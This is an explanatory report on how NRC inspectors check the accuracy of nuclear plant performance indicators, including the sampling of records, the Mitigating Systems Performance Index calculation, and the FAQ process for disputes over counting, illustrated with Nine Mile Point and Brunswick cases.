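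Other indicators depend on far more records than an inspector could read. For coolant activity, the inspector compared a selection of laboratory results with the highest value the licensee had reported for the month. A single higher result would show that the reported maximum was wrong. For leakage, the inspector compared daily measurements with the reported figure and checked that the plant was reporting the right kind of leakage. Some plants, mostly boiling water reactors, have a license limit on total leakage, so they must report the total and not only leakage from identified sources.

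For drill performance, inspectors were to review every real emergency and evaluated exercise but only some of the smaller drills and training sessions. They also checked that the first notification to outside authorities went out within 15 minutes, since a later one could not count as a success. They checked whether the licensee had entered a sample of the failures in its corrective action program. In 2004, inspectors accepted the licensee's own assessments for most of the remaining data if the sampled forms were accurate.

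The errors an inspector can find depend on where the sample comes from. To check drill participation, inspectors chose people the licensee had reported as participants and looked for them in the attendance records. This could show that someone had received credit without attending, but not that a key person was missing from the staff total. To find those omissions, inspectors also compared the reported total with all the key positions.

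For radiation exposure, inspectors started with plant records rather than the reported count. They took records of people leaving controlled areas with a radiation dose above 100 millirem and read at least ten to see whether each dose was within the limits of the work permit. If a worker received more than 100 millirem of unplanned dose, the event belonged in the indicator. These exit records exist whether or not the licensee classified the exposure correctly, so inspectors can use them to find events missing from the count.

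### Watching the measurement

Records can match even when the original measurement was wrong. If a technician always takes a coolant sample incorrectly, the same error can carry through to the laboratory result, the monthly maximum and the report to the NRC. For some indicators, inspectors could therefore watch plant staff collect the data.

In 2004 the NRC's coolant activity check included watching a chemistry technician take and analyze a coolant sample. The NRC had made this step optional by the 2017 edition of the inspection procedure, and it was still optional in 2025. Inspectors could also watch the test that determines the leak rate, or the calibration of equipment that monitors radioactive releases. They recorded the time under other inspection procedures, and the same observation could count toward the work those procedures required.

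Watching tests can reveal practices that a table of results may hide. Under the 2017 guidance on emergency sirens, whose indicator the NRC has since retired, inspectors were to watch siren tests for "pre-conditioning," which means working on equipment just before a test so that it is more likely to pass. They were also to check whether a plant ran more unscheduled tests after a siren failed. If one test in 20 fails, the success rate is 95 percent. Counting 20 more successful tests would raise it to 97.5 percent without making any siren more reliable.

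An inspector who watches workers take a sample or run a test sees only one of many, and people may take more care when watched. Observation can therefore reveal a bad instrument or method more readily than an occasional lapse.

On their rounds, resident inspectors also checked that doors to high radiation areas were locked and looked for leaks that might release radioactive material through unmonitored routes. They reported any problem to regional inspectors, who could check whether it should be counted in an indicator.

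### Safety system functional failures

Safety system functional failures show both how useful a second report can be and where it stops helping. In Revision 7, NEI defines one as an event or condition that could have prevented structures or systems from doing any of four jobs:

- shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down;
- removing residual heat;
- controlling the release of radioactive material;
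- limiting the consequences of an accident.

The definition uses the same wording as the LER regulation, 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(v). Because it includes what "could have" happened, many of these failures involve no broken equipment. An engineer might discover that a pipe support would not survive an earthquake. NEI therefore does not assign the indicator a level of risk and treats it as a possible early sign of more important equipment problems. For a pressurized water reactor, the indicator is Green with up to five failures in four quarters and White with six or more, and it has no Yellow or Red level.

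A licensee cannot report a functional failure without a licensee event report (LER), so the inspector could start with the LERs and check the reported count against them. The licensee enters the LER number in its comments on the data, which makes it easier to match the LERs to the reported failures. Inspectors could make this check while reviewing LERs for event follow-up.

An inspector who counts only the LERs with the box for functional failures checked may get the wrong total. The regulation's paragraphs overlap, so an event reported under another paragraph may also be a functional failure, and one LER can contain more than one failure. If the staff repair a system, declare it fit for service, and later learn that it was broken the whole time, the plant counts multiple failures, even if they appear in the same LER. If the staff never knew about the problem, the plant counts one failure.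 It also counts one when a single event disables several systems, or when engineers investigating a failure discover others.

Sites with more than one reactor need a further check. An LER has a field for other facilities that the event affected. If the licensee names a second reactor there but counts the failure only for the first, the inspector should find out whether it belongs in both counts.

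The hardest part is an exclusion for engineering analysis. Licensees sometimes declare a system inoperable as a precaution before they know whether it could have worked. If a later analysis shows that it could have performed its safety function, the event does not count, even if the plant took the system out of service to do the analysis. The exclusion removes a reason to delay declaring a doubtful system inoperable, but it also lets the licensee's own engineers remove a failure from the count.

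Suppose a pressurized water reactor has had five functional failures in the last four quarters. In May, its engineers find that a set of pumps could overheat when the river that cools them is warm. The licensee declares the system inoperable and submits a licensee event report (LER) with the functional failure box checked. The engineers then calculate that the pumps would have kept running with river water at up to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, so the licensee leaves the event out of its quarterly data and the indicator stays Green.

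An inspector who follows the January 2025 guidance sees the checked box, finds no matching failure in the indicator, and asks for the analysis. The inspector then checks whether its assumptions are valid. If plant logs show that the river reached 86 degrees the previous August, when the pumps already had the problem, the analysis doesn't cover the conditions that occurred. Unless the engineers can show that the pumps would have worked at 86 degrees, the failure must be counted, which brings the total to six and turns the indicator White.

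The inspector should also check that the analysis addresses the definition of a functional failure. Showing that the pumps work after a repair would not be enough, because the indicator concerns whether they could have performed their function before it. Under Revision 7, an event counts if there was a "reasonable expectation" that it would prevent a safety function. The licensee and the inspector can disagree about whether that expectation was reasonable even if they agree on every number in the calculation.

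An inspector had little more than an hour per indicator on average, so they could question the assumptions in such an analysis but would rarely have time to redo it. Other inspection procedures helped, particularly the one for reviewing how licensees decide whether equipment is operable.

If a licensee wrongly decides that an event needs no LER, the event will be missing from both the LERs and the indicator data, and neither comparison nor analysis will reveal it. An inspector would have to find it elsewhere, perhaps in the corrective action program or while inspecting the equipment. However, failing to submit a required LER violates a regulation, so licensees have more reason to be careful with LERs than with the indicator data alone.

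Only two of the 53 entries in the NRC's FAQ archive for Revision 8 concern this indicator, one about protection from debris thrown by a tornado and one about a failure at Browns Ferry. This may be partly because NEI sends questions about the NRC's event reporting guidance to the NRC branch responsible for it instead of putting them through the FAQ process.

### What a sample can miss

The minimum of ten exposure records allows a simple calculation. As an illustration, suppose that a plant has 200 exit records above 100 millirem and that four of them are wrong. An inspector reads ten, chosen at random, and leaves 190 unread. The inspector misses the problem only if all four wrong records are among those 190:

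**Chance of missing all four = (190 ÷ 200) × (189 ÷ 199) × (188 ÷ 198) × (187 ÷ 197) = 0.81**

The chance of reading at least one wrong record is therefore about 19 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of wrong records and the number of records the inspector reads.

| Records read, out of 200 | 1 wrong | 4 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 66% |
| 30 | 15% | 48% | 97% |
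| 100 | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

A sample of ten records will probably reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss an isolated one. To have a 95 percent chance of reading at least one of the four wrong records, the inspector would need to read 105 of the 200. A clean sample also does not establish that the error rate is low. Even if 50 of the 200 records were wrong, ten chosen at random would all be correct about 5 percent of the time.

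Yearly checks make inspectors more likely to find an error that continues from year to year. If a plant had four wrong records in 200 every year and an inspector read a new random sample of ten each year, the chance of finding at least one wrong record over five years would be about 64 percent. If the plant made a mistake in only one year, the inspector would have only that year's sample in which to find it.

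Inspectors choose records by judgment, so these percentages don't describe what they achieved. In 2004 the NRC told them to choose this way and not to try to verify every input. An experienced inspector who went straight to the largest doses or to a job that went badly might have a much better than 19 percent chance of finding a mistake. One who picked the most convenient records, or returned to the same kind of job each year, might do worse. Because the records are chosen by judgment, nobody can use the result to estimate how many of the unread ones are wrong.

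A wrong record also doesn't always make the indicator wrong. A small error in a recorded dose may not affect the count, while correctly classifying a single missed unplanned exposure would add to it. In the 19 percent example, the inspector might notice an error in the records but would still have to find out whether it changes the count.

An inspector could read every record and still miss some problems. For example, a plant might wait 72 hours to reduce power after discovering a fault, simply to avoid a count. Its records would match its report, so the inspector would have to ask the operators why they waited. The NRC gave this example in 2004 when it warned inspectors to be alert to such behavior. The January 2025 edition of its instructions to inspectors has no such warning, although in it the NRC asks them to tell the agency when following the guideline leads a plant to act less safely.

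## How inspectors check the index of safety-system reliability

Inspectors can check a scram count against a separate set of event reports, but they have no comparable source for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), the calculation behind five of the indicators. A licensee calculates the MSPI from equipment downtime and failures, which appear in plant records, and from coefficients that its engineers take from the plant's probabilistic risk model. Inspectors can trace downtime to log entries, but they can trace the coefficients only to the model, which takes a specialist to judge.

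Until 2026, IP 71151 required 16 checks a year at a site with one reactor, and five of them were checks of the MSPI. The MSPI checks are now optional, but licensees still report the index.

In April 2006 the index replaced a simpler indicator of how long safety systems were out of service. The NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Verification* (2006), an instruction to inspectors, lists the older indicator's weaknesses. Its thresholds came from generic plant models, and it was based on the functions in systems' design documents, even those that mattered little to risk. It did not measure equipment failures directly, and it counted a cooling system's downtime against every system that depended on the cooling. The new index fixed these problems but is much harder to check.

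### From downtime to risk

To build a probabilistic risk model, engineers work out which combinations of faults, equipment failures and human errors could damage the reactor core. They estimate how often each combination would happen and add up these estimates to get the core damage frequency. A frequency of 2×10⁻⁵ per year means one core damage accident in 50,000 years of operation, on average.

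The NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI* calls for the model behind MSPI to be a "level 1" model at full power. It stops at core damage without following the radioactive release, and it does not cover accidents during a shutdown. It includes only what the NRC calls internal initiating events, which exclude earthquakes.

Engineers can use the model to ask how much a piece of equipment matters. They calculate the core damage frequency once with the equipment certain to fail and once with it certain to work. The difference is its Birnbaum importance:

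**Birnbaum importance = core damage frequency with the equipment failed − core damage frequency with it working**

If the two results are 4×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵ per year, the Birnbaum importance is 2×10⁻⁵. Some plants start from the Fussell-Vesely importance instead, which is the share of the core damage frequency that involves a failure of the equipment. They multiply that share by the core damage frequency and divide by the probability of the failure to get the Birnbaum value.

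In an early draft of the rules, NEI (2002) defined MSPI as the sum of changes in a simplified core damage frequency, relative to baseline values. One part of the sum, the unavailability index (UAI), covers equipment that was out of service. Licensees calculate it for each train, which is one of the parallel sets of pumps, valves and pipes in a safety system, and then add up the trains:

**UAI for one train = Birnbaum importance × (actual unavailability − baseline unavailability)**

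Unavailability is the number of hours the train was out of service while the reactor was critical, divided by all critical hours, over the previous 12 quarters. Suppose a train has a Birnbaum importance of 2×10⁻⁵ per year and was out of service for 150 hours more than its baseline, in 24,000 critical hours. It adds:

**2×10⁻⁵ × (150 ÷ 24,000) = 1.25×10⁻⁷ per year**

The indicator turns White above 10⁻⁶, so this train contributes an eighth of the threshold. If the coefficient were ten times larger, 2×10⁻⁴, identical plant logs with the same 150 hours would add 1.25×10⁻⁶, enough to turn the indicator White even if the other trains added nothing.

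Downtime, like scrams, has a larger effect when a plant has few critical hours. The NRC's *NEI 99-02 FAQ 14-02 Fort Calhoun MSPI* (2014) contains projections for a plant with few recent critical hours. They assumed one failure, with some downtime, in the emergency power system at the end of 2014. The plant would then have had only 35.6 percent of its baseline critical hours, and the index would have risen from 3.0×10⁻⁷ to 1.2×10⁻⁶. About 60 percent of the higher figure came from unavailability, including two planned diesel generator overhauls of 103 hours each. In the following quarter, the index would have fallen to 9.2×10⁻⁷ as a failure from February 2012 dropped out of the calculation.

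### Failures and thresholds

The unreliability index (URI) covers equipment that fails when the plant needs it. A valve can fail to open or close on demand. A pump can also start and then stop too soon, and a diesel generator can start but fail to take up its electrical load. Each way of failing has its own Birnbaum importance, and the licensee adds up all of them for all the monitored components in the system:

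**URI = sum of [Birnbaum importance × (current unreliability − baseline unreliability)]**

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) is the sum of an unavailability index (UAI) and an unreliability index (URI). A result above 10⁻⁶ is White, above 10⁻⁵ Yellow, and above 10⁻⁴ Red. Either part can be negative if the equipment did better than its baseline, so good performance in one can offset poor performance in the other.

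Rounding can determine whether a result very close to a threshold exceeds it. In the second quarter of 2008, one plant had a UAI of 1.3×10⁻⁷ and a URI of 9.1×10⁻⁷, which add up to 1.04×10⁻⁶. Rounded to two significant figures, the total is 1.0×10⁻⁶, which does not exceed the threshold. A package of FAQs from the NRC (2008) lists ten such results and concludes that, under a standard engineering rule for rounding, seven should have been shown as exceeding the threshold. NEI's October 2009 edition of the guideline still called for results to be rounded to the same number of figures as the thresholds.

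A cap also limits how much the single most important failure can add to the index, so that one chance failure is less likely to change the color. The cap does not apply once the uncapped index passes 10⁻⁵. In 2008 the licensee of Salem 1 pointed out that the guideline and the industry's software treated a value of exactly 10⁻⁵ differently. The NRC's *FAQ 85.0* proposed rewording the guideline to match the software, and the 2009 edition did so. Before that change, an inspector recalculating such a case from the guideline would have got a different answer from the licensee, even if both had done the arithmetic correctly.

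At some plants a system has a small effect on risk because other equipment can do the same job. Its components could then fail repeatedly while the index stayed below 10⁻⁶. Appendix F of the guideline therefore has a separate performance limit for each group of similar components, based on failures over three years:

**Maximum failures = (4.65 × expected failures) + 4.2**

If engineers expect one failure in a group over three years, the limit is about nine failures. Exceeding it makes the indicator White even if the index is Green. This limit depends much less on the risk model, so it gives some protection against a coefficient that is too low. However, that protection takes effect only after far more failures than expected.

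### Checking the hours

In the January 2025 edition of IP 71151, the NRC recommended that inspectors collect examples of failures and downtime all year, during their daily reviews of the corrective action program and other inspections. During the MSPI check, they could then see whether the licensee had counted those examples. This made better use of a short check than starting from the licensee's list would have.

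Inspectors then sampled the hours in plant logs and compared them with the licensee's data sheets and with a "derivation report," a software printout of the inputs behind the result. If a train had been out of service many times, they did not have to verify every hour and concentrated on unplanned downtime and planned work that ran long. If a train had so little effect on risk that even a large number of hours would hardly change the index, they only had to decide whether the total looked reasonable.

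Not all downtime counts toward the index. Under the NRC's 2006 instructions, licensees could list routine tests that made a train unavailable for less than 15 minutes and leave those minutes out. They could also leave out downtime from a second list of tests, during which an operator could quickly restore the train by following simple steps in a written procedure. Inspectors sampled both lists. For a test on the first list, they could check the control room log to see how long it had taken in the past.

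The licensee counts hours from when someone discovers the problem until the train can do its job again (NRC FAQ, 2008), so the index can omit almost all of a long outage. Suppose operators leave a valve shut for 60 days and discover the mistake only two hours before they open it. The train has been unable to work for 1,440 hours, but the licensee counts two. With a Birnbaum importance of 2×10⁻⁵ and 24,000 critical hours, the full 1,440 hours would have added 1.2×10⁻⁶ to the index, enough to make it White. The two hours add less than 2×10⁻⁹. A Green index therefore does not rule out a serious problem with the system. According to the NRC's *FAQ 09-01*, inspectors instead assess the period before discovery as a possible inspection finding.

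### Checking failures and demands

Inspectors searched the corrective action program and engineering documents for failures of every monitored component and checked that the licensee had recorded each one as the right type. The type matters because a failure to start and a failure to keep running can have very different coefficients. A shut valve that only makes a train unavailable counts toward the unavailability index (UAI), but if the pump runs against the valve and breaks, the licensee must also count a pump failure.

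Other plant records can mislead an inspector about what counts as a failure under MSPI. The NRC gives the example of a pump that must deliver 500 gallons a minute under the plant's license but only 450 to perform its function under MSPI. If a test shows 475, the plant must declare the pump inoperable, but the pump has not failed under MSPI. A functional failure under the NRC's maintenance rule, which requires licensees to monitor how well their maintenance works, is not always a failure under MSPI either.

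A failure in a test right after maintenance counts only if its cause was independent of the maintenance. Demands and failures during a shutdown count when the equipment was performing a function that the index monitors at power. NEI clarified in Revision 7 that the pump that moves fuel to a diesel generator is within the generator's boundary, which affects where the licensee enters a fuel pump failure.

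To calculate a failure rate, the licensee also needs the number of demands (times the equipment had to start or move) and the hours it ran. Some licensees count these and others estimate them. An estimate that is too high makes the equipment look more reliable than it is, because it divides the same failures by a larger number. Four failures in 200 starts is a failure rate of 2 percent, but the rate falls to 1 percent if the licensee estimates 400 starts.

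The index reduces this effect by combining the plant's record with industry experience. As a simplified example, suppose the industry data count as one failure in 1,000 starts, which also gives a baseline of 0.1 percent, and the Birnbaum importance is 3.5×10⁻⁴ per year.

| | True starts | Overstated starts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's record | 4 failures in 200 | 4 failures in 400 |
| Combined with industry data | 5 in 1,200 = 0.42% | 5 in 1,400 = 0.36% |
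| Above the baseline by | 0.32 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| Contribution to URI | 1.1×10⁻⁶ (White) | 9.0×10⁻⁷ (Green) |

Doubling the estimated starts reduces the unreliability index (URI) by about a fifth, which is enough to change the indicator's color. Every failure is in the plant's records, so an inspector who checked only the failures would find nothing wrong.

The NRC asked inspectors to check whether the licensee used actual counts or estimates of equipment use. They checked counts for errors in addition. They compared estimates with the results of routine tests and with times when operators ran the equipment for other reasons. Routine tests follow a schedule, so estimates based on them should stay steady, while other use can vary from year to year. If a new assumption changed the estimate for a component by more than 25 percent, the licensee had to update its MSPI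 basis document, which records how it set up the index for that plant.

### Changes to the baseline

A licensee can also improve its index by raising the baseline. The planned part of the baseline comes from the plant's own maintenance and testing, originally from 2002 to 2004, and the unplanned part is a fixed industry value. The rules for comparing actual hours with the two parts differ, as this hypothetical example with 24,000 critical hours shows.

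| Hours out of service | Baseline | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 240 | 300 | 180 |
| Unplanned | 60 | 150 | 20 |
| Difference that enters UAI | | 60 + 90 = 150 | 0 − 40 = −40 |

Plant B gets credit for having less unplanned downtime than the industry baseline, but not for its 60 fewer hours of planned work, because the licensee must use its planned baseline whenever the planned hours fall below it. A plant therefore cannot improve its index by skipping maintenance. But if Plant A raised its planned baseline to 300 hours, it would remove 60 hours from its total without changing anything at the plant.

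Licensees rarely change the planned baseline. When one did, inspectors had to review the reason and check that the change followed Appendix F. A long shutdown can distort the new baseline, which is planned downtime divided by critical hours. If a plant has 240 hours of planned downtime in 24,000 critical hours, its baseline is 1 percent, but if a long outage leaves only 16,000 critical hours, the same downtime gives 1.5 percent. The plant could later have 360 hours of planned downtime in 24,000 critical hours without exceeding that baseline. In a 2017 FAQ, the NRC staff agreed that licensees adjusting their baseline should use the latest three-year period without a shutdown of more than six months.

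### Changes to the risk model

Licensees revise their risk models when they modify the plant, correct mistakes or collect better data. A revision can change the index even if no equipment has failed, so inspectors had to find out whether the licensee had revised its model since the last check. They checked the basis document's revision history and compared the document's coefficients with those in the derivation report. If the licensee had not updated the basis document in time, it should have shown that the change would not significantly affect the index.

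FAQ 14-01, which took effect on 31 March 2016, concerns the technical adequacy of the risk models used for MSPI. It revised the guideline's Appendix G, to which the NRC referred inspectors in 2025 for the rules on model updates. While preparing the index with the industry, the NRC had expected licensees to resolve the more important problems that outside reviewers had found in their models, or to show that those problems did not affect MSPI. Licensees also had to assess their models against an engineering standard and record the results in the basis document.

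The 2025 guidance suggested that inspectors sample coefficients that had changed by more than 25 percent since the last revision and confirm the cause, such as a plant modification or a model correction. For example, a drop in a train's Birnbaum importance from 2×10⁻⁵ to 1.4×10⁻⁵ would qualify because it is a 30 percent change. If the train had 150 excess hours in 24,000, that drop would lower its contribution from 1.25×10⁻⁷ to about 0.9×10⁻⁷. Inspectors were also to review any change in what counted as success for a component.

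Several reductions can together exceed the 25 percent guideline even if none does individually. If a licensee lowered a coefficient by 20 percent in each of four revisions, it would end at 41 percent of its original value. The licensee must report every coefficient change in a comment with its quarterly data. NEI specifies that the automatic comment from the industry software is not enough and that the plant must describe what it changed. An inspector could follow the series of reductions through these comments, but would not find it by applying the 25 percent guideline to each change.

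### Trains and plants outside the index

Some trains have so little effect on risk that monitoring their unavailability is pointless. The NRC staff noted in 2015 that some could be unavailable for hundreds of thousands of hours and the index would remain Green, although three years contain only about 26,000 hours. The industry proposed to stop monitoring the unavailability of such trains, and the staff accepted its wording. The resulting FAQ 15-03, which took effect on 17 November 2015, lets licensees exclude a train from this monitoring if its adjusted Birnbaum importance is below 10⁻⁷.

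The formula supports excluding these trains. A train's unavailability can be at most 1, so even one that was out of service for the whole three years would add less than 10⁻⁷ to the index, a tenth of the White threshold. But the exclusion depends on the coefficient being right. An update to the risk model can raise the coefficient above the limit, so the NRC told inspectors to watch for changes that affected excluded trains. A later FAQ covers returning trains to monitoring after such an update.

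The NRC excludes AP1000-type plants from the index, which fits their design. In an accident, these plants rely on gravity, natural circulation and stored water for cooling, and much less on the diesel generators and powered pumps that the index tracks. Their designers also estimate core damage frequencies below 10⁻⁶ per year, so the frequency at such a plant could double without rising by the 10⁻⁶ needed for a White rating. Without the five MSPI indicators, these plants have only one indicator for mitigating systems, the count of safety system functional failures.

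### The start-up check in 2006

The NRC examined the index more closely when it was new, starting with a trial at 20 reactors, including Limerick, Palo Verde and South Texas. Inspectors checked the reported data under the NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Pilot Verification*. The agency's research office did its own analysis of the results and published it as *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*.

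All plants switched to the index on 1 April 2006. Before then, a team of NRC staff and contractors who had helped develop it audited samples from the licensees' basis documents. They looked at system boundaries, the choice of components, the baselines, and whether licensees had resolved concerns about their risk models. Inspectors then had until the end of 2006 to carry out Temporary Instruction 2515/169, a one-time check of the data behind the first regular results, which covered the second quarter of that year.

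This check covered more than the later yearly checks. For each system, inspectors calculated the baseline for planned downtime themselves and compared it with the licensee's figure. Much of the baseline came from data for the older indicator, which licensees had to adjust by removing some kinds of hours and adding others. Inspectors looked especially for hours that a licensee had subtracted twice. They also had to verify the 2005 data, because nobody had done the usual checks of these systems that year.

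The NRC estimated that checking the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) would take 30 to 40 hours at a site with two reactors. In 2025 it allowed 25 to 31 hours a year for checking all the indicators at such a site. If those hours were divided equally among the checks, the MSPI checks would have received about 9 to 11 hours. The inspectors had received a two-hour presentation on the index, and the NRC told them they did not need to understand its calculation in detail.

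For each plant, inspectors had to answer five questions. Three covered whether the sampled baseline hours, actual hours and failure data were accurate. The other two covered serious errors in the reported data that changed an indicator's color, and problems in the basis document that changed a system boundary, a color or the list of monitored components. The answers went into each plant's inspection report and to a contact in the regional office. The instruction did not require a national summary, so finding an overall error rate for the start-up check would mean compiling the individual reports.

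### Why a matching coefficient may still be wrong

In the yearly check, inspectors confirmed that the licensee had transferred the right numbers from its risk model to the index, but they did not inspect the model. In its 2025 guidance, the NRC explicitly said that the review of changed coefficients did not include inspecting the model, and it told inspectors with concerns about a model change to consult one of its senior risk analysts.

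Suppose an engineer overlooked a way for two trains to fail together, so that the model gives a Birnbaum importance of 2×10⁻⁵ when it should give 2×10⁻⁴. The basis document, the derivation report and the quarterly data would all contain the same wrong number. With the 150 excess hours from the earlier example, the indicator would be Green at 1.25×10⁻⁷ when it should be White at 1.25×10⁻⁶. An inspector could verify every hour and every transfer without finding the mistake. If the value had been wrong since the index began, the 25 percent guideline would not reveal the mistake either, because the coefficient would never have changed.

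Similar errors do occur. An FAQ in the NRC archive, effective April 2016, concerns a mistake in the D.C. Cook plant's risk model that affected its MSPI. Outside reviews of the models and the 2006 audit gave the NRC some reason to trust the coefficients, and fully inspecting each model would have taken far more time than the yearly check allowed. Since the 2026 change, inspectors don't have to check the transfer of the numbers either. The licensee's published comments on coefficient changes give only its own account of them.

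## How disputes over counting are settled

A licensee and an inspector can agree on the facts of an event but disagree about whether NEI 99-02 requires the plant to count it. Neither has the final say. The licensee can submit the question as an FAQ to a working group of NRC staff and industry representatives that meets in public. If the group can't agree, an NRC manager decides.

Chapter 0608 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Performance Indicator Program*, describes the procedure for settling disputes over counting. The February 2019 edition contains only guidance, so the steps below are usual but not mandatory.

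### From a disagreement to an approved answer

An inspector who doubts a count first describes the event and the guideline passage in question to the indicator program lead at NRC headquarters. The lead considers how clear the passage is and what it was meant to achieve, and gives the inspector an initial interpretation. The inspector then discusses that interpretation with the licensee.

If the licensee and the inspector still disagree, the licensee can submit an FAQ, which sends the question to the working group. If it does not do so promptly, the inspector treats the count as a reporting discrepancy and considers enforcement. Disputes about a plant's design, the terms of its license or the event reporting rules do not qualify for an FAQ and go to other NRC specialists, even if the answer would change an indicator.

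An FAQ normally goes through these steps:

1. A licensee that belongs to NEI sends its question to NEI's ROP Task Force, which reviews it before bringing it to the working group. Licensees outside NEI send theirs to the NRC.
2. The industry introduces the question at a public meeting, and the resident inspector should call in to explain the other view. The NRC posts the draft on its website. If the draft contains security information about a plant, the NRC withholds it and settles the question in a closed meeting.
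3. The group discusses the question, often at several meetings, and may revise the draft as it learns more about the event.
4. NRC staff write a tentative answer with a proposed effective date. It normally stays tentative until the next meeting, so that others can comment.
5. If the group agrees, the answer becomes final. If it still disagrees, typically by the second meeting after the introduction, the director of the NRC division responsible for inspection decides and announces the decision at a public meeting.
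6. The NRC publishes the final answer with its reasons. From the effective date, licensees and inspectors treat it as an extension of NEI 99-02.
7. NEI writes the answer into the next revision of the guideline, NRC staff check that it did so correctly, and the agency moves the FAQ to its archive.

The group can also withdraw a question, in which case the NRC should record why. The director's decision is the only formal ruling on the question, although the chapter calls it an appeal.

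The FAQ form separates facts from interpretation. The licensee cites the page and lines of the guideline, describes the event, lists earlier FAQs that may be relevant, and proposes an answer. It must also explain any disagreement with the inspectors about the facts. The working group cannot investigate an event itself, so having the facts on the form lets it concentrate on what the rules mean.

A question can stay open through one or more quarterly reports, and licensees have handled this in different ways. After a coolant leak in 2019, the licensee of Brunswick 1 reported the indicator as White and then asked the NRC for an exception. The licensee of Salem 2 left out a disputed scram in 2003 because it believed the rules did not count it. During a dispute, an indicator's public color can therefore depend on how the licensee interprets the rules. Licensees should attach a comment in such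 cases so that readers know the color may change.

### Disagreements about what the rules mean

In December 2001, the NRC posted a case that depended on which of two paragraphs applied. A plant had a leak in the water system that cools its generator, so the operators reduced power to take the turbine out of service. When they tripped the turbine, the condenser lost its vacuum and they had to scram the reactor. Air had leaked in because workers had not properly tightened the cover of an access opening.

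The licensee wanted to count only a scram, citing a paragraph under which a problem that begins with a power reduction and ends in a reactor trip counts only in the scram indicator. The resident inspectors wanted to count an unplanned power change as well, citing a different paragraph about new problems that arise during a planned power change. The answer supported the inspectors because the reduction and the scram had different causes.

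The dispute at Nine Mile Point 1, a boiling water reactor in New York, was harder. On 6 September 2017, a feedwater control valve closed by itself. The reactor scrammed automatically on low water level. As the level fell further, the valves on the main steam lines shut, cutting the reactor off from its main condenser, where steam normally goes after a scram. The operators controlled the pressure with an emergency condenser, a separate cooling system for this situation, until they could reopen the steam valves.

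Everyone agreed that this was an unplanned scram. The dispute was over whether it also belonged in the indicator for complicated scrams. The guideline has six questions for boiling water reactors, and a scram is complicated if the answer to any of them is yes. The last is whether stabilizing the reactor after the initial transient met the conditions for entering the emergency operating procedures.

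In the NRC's *FAQ 20-01*, the inspectors answered yes. Under the emergency procedure, operators were supposed to control pressure with the turbine bypass valves, which send steam to the main condenser. Those valves were unavailable, so the operators had to use a system that the procedure listed as an alternate. The inspectors also cited a 2018 FAQ's definition of the initial transient, under which the long or repeated use of relief valves after the steam lines close is not part of a routine scram.

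The licensee answered no. The only condition met for entering the emergency procedure was low water level, which is normal after a scram at this plant. Pressure peaked at 1,005 pounds per square inch, below the 1,080 that would have been a second reason to enter the procedure, and no relief valve opened. The operators used only their normal scram procedures, which allowed them to use the emergency condenser.

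The two sides agreed on the facts, although not all of them were exact. Both said about eight minutes passed before the operators reopened the steam valves. The plant's own timeline shows that the emergency condenser went into service at 11:58:45 and the steam valves reopened at 12:03:31, less than five minutes later. The difference did not affect the outcome because the guideline's question has no time limit.

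The NRC's tentative answer supported the licensee. Its staff found that using the emergency condenser had not delayed the operators and that the procedures named it in the same place as the bypass valves. They set aside the 2018 FAQ because it had taken effect after the event. In June 2020 the NRC staff and the industry task force agreed to make the tentative answer final.

The scram still counted as an ordinary scram, but not as a complicated one. A single complicated scram would have left the complicated-scram indicator Green anyway. The June 2020 decision also came too late to affect a current color, because an event from the third quarter of 2017 leaves the calculation after the second quarter of 2018.

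The staff limited the ruling to this event and warned against applying it to other scrams in which operators use an emergency condenser. They also saw no need to revise the guideline. This avoids basing a broad rule on one fortunate sequence of events, but the next licensee with a similar scram can't be sure how to count it.

### Asking for an exception

Some licensees accept that an event counts under the rules but ask the NRC not to apply them. Duke Energy, the licensee of Brunswick in North Carolina, made such a request after a leak on 28 March 2019. Unit 1 was at full power when a one-inch coupling on an instrument line split all the way around and steam escaped inside the containment. The operators could not isolate the leak. They declared an emergency half an hour later, shut the reactor down in under two hours, and then had to reduce the pressure to stop the steam from escaping.

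Brunswick's license limits total leakage to 25 gallons a minute, and the leakage indicator turns White above half the limit, or 12.5 gallons. The plant recorded these readings after the split:

| Time | Leakage (gallons a minute) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 8.3 | 33% |
| 8 p.m. | 11.51 | 46% |
| Midnight | 13.93 | 56% |

At 2:38 a.m. the reactor reached a condition in which the measurement was no longer required, so the midnight reading was the last one. It was also the only one that month above 12.5. Duke took readings every four hours, although the plant's own program required them only every eight. If Duke had taken them every eight hours, with one at 8 p.m., the next would have been due at 4 a.m., when none was needed. The highest reading would then have been 11.51, and the indicator would have stayed Green.

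In the NRC's *NEI 99-02 FAQ 19-02* (2019), Duke gave several reasons for an exception. The indicator was meant to reveal plants that let small leaks grow, on the assumption that pipes usually leak before they break. This coupling had become brittle after about 30 years of exposure to heat and hydrogen, and it broke without leaking first. Leakage readings had risen a day and a half earlier, but Duke traced the rise to a faulty valve that let pumped water flow back and pass through the counter twice. The operators had acted promptly, and Duke had replaced every similar coupling exposed to reactor steam at both units. The NRC had also looked at the event and decided against a special inspection, so Duke thought the inspection that follows a White indicator would partly repeat that work.

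The company also argued that if leakage during a shutdown could turn the indicator White, operators might be tempted to reduce the pressure faster and with less control.

The senior resident inspector found the account factually correct and had no comments, but the NRC refused the exception. Under the guideline, any leakage reading taken by the method in the license counts, with no exemption for sudden breaks. The staff accepted that pipes usually leak before they break, but the indicator was meant to monitor whether the cooling system was intact, and the system plainly had not been. Discounting a leak because it was sudden, or because the licensee responded well, would be "wholly inconsistent" with that purpose.

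The staff also declined to consider whether a further inspection would be useful. The NRC can depart from the Action Matrix if the usual response to a White indicator is unreasonable, but it decides that separately, after determining the color. Keeping the two decisions separate is sound, because an indicator that also depended on how well the licensee responded afterwards would measure two things at once, and nobody reading the color could tell which had changed. However, the staff did not respond to Duke's strongest argument, which was about incentives.

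The White result stood because one reading was 1.43 gallons a minute above the threshold. The result was a reason to move Brunswick 1 to Column 2.

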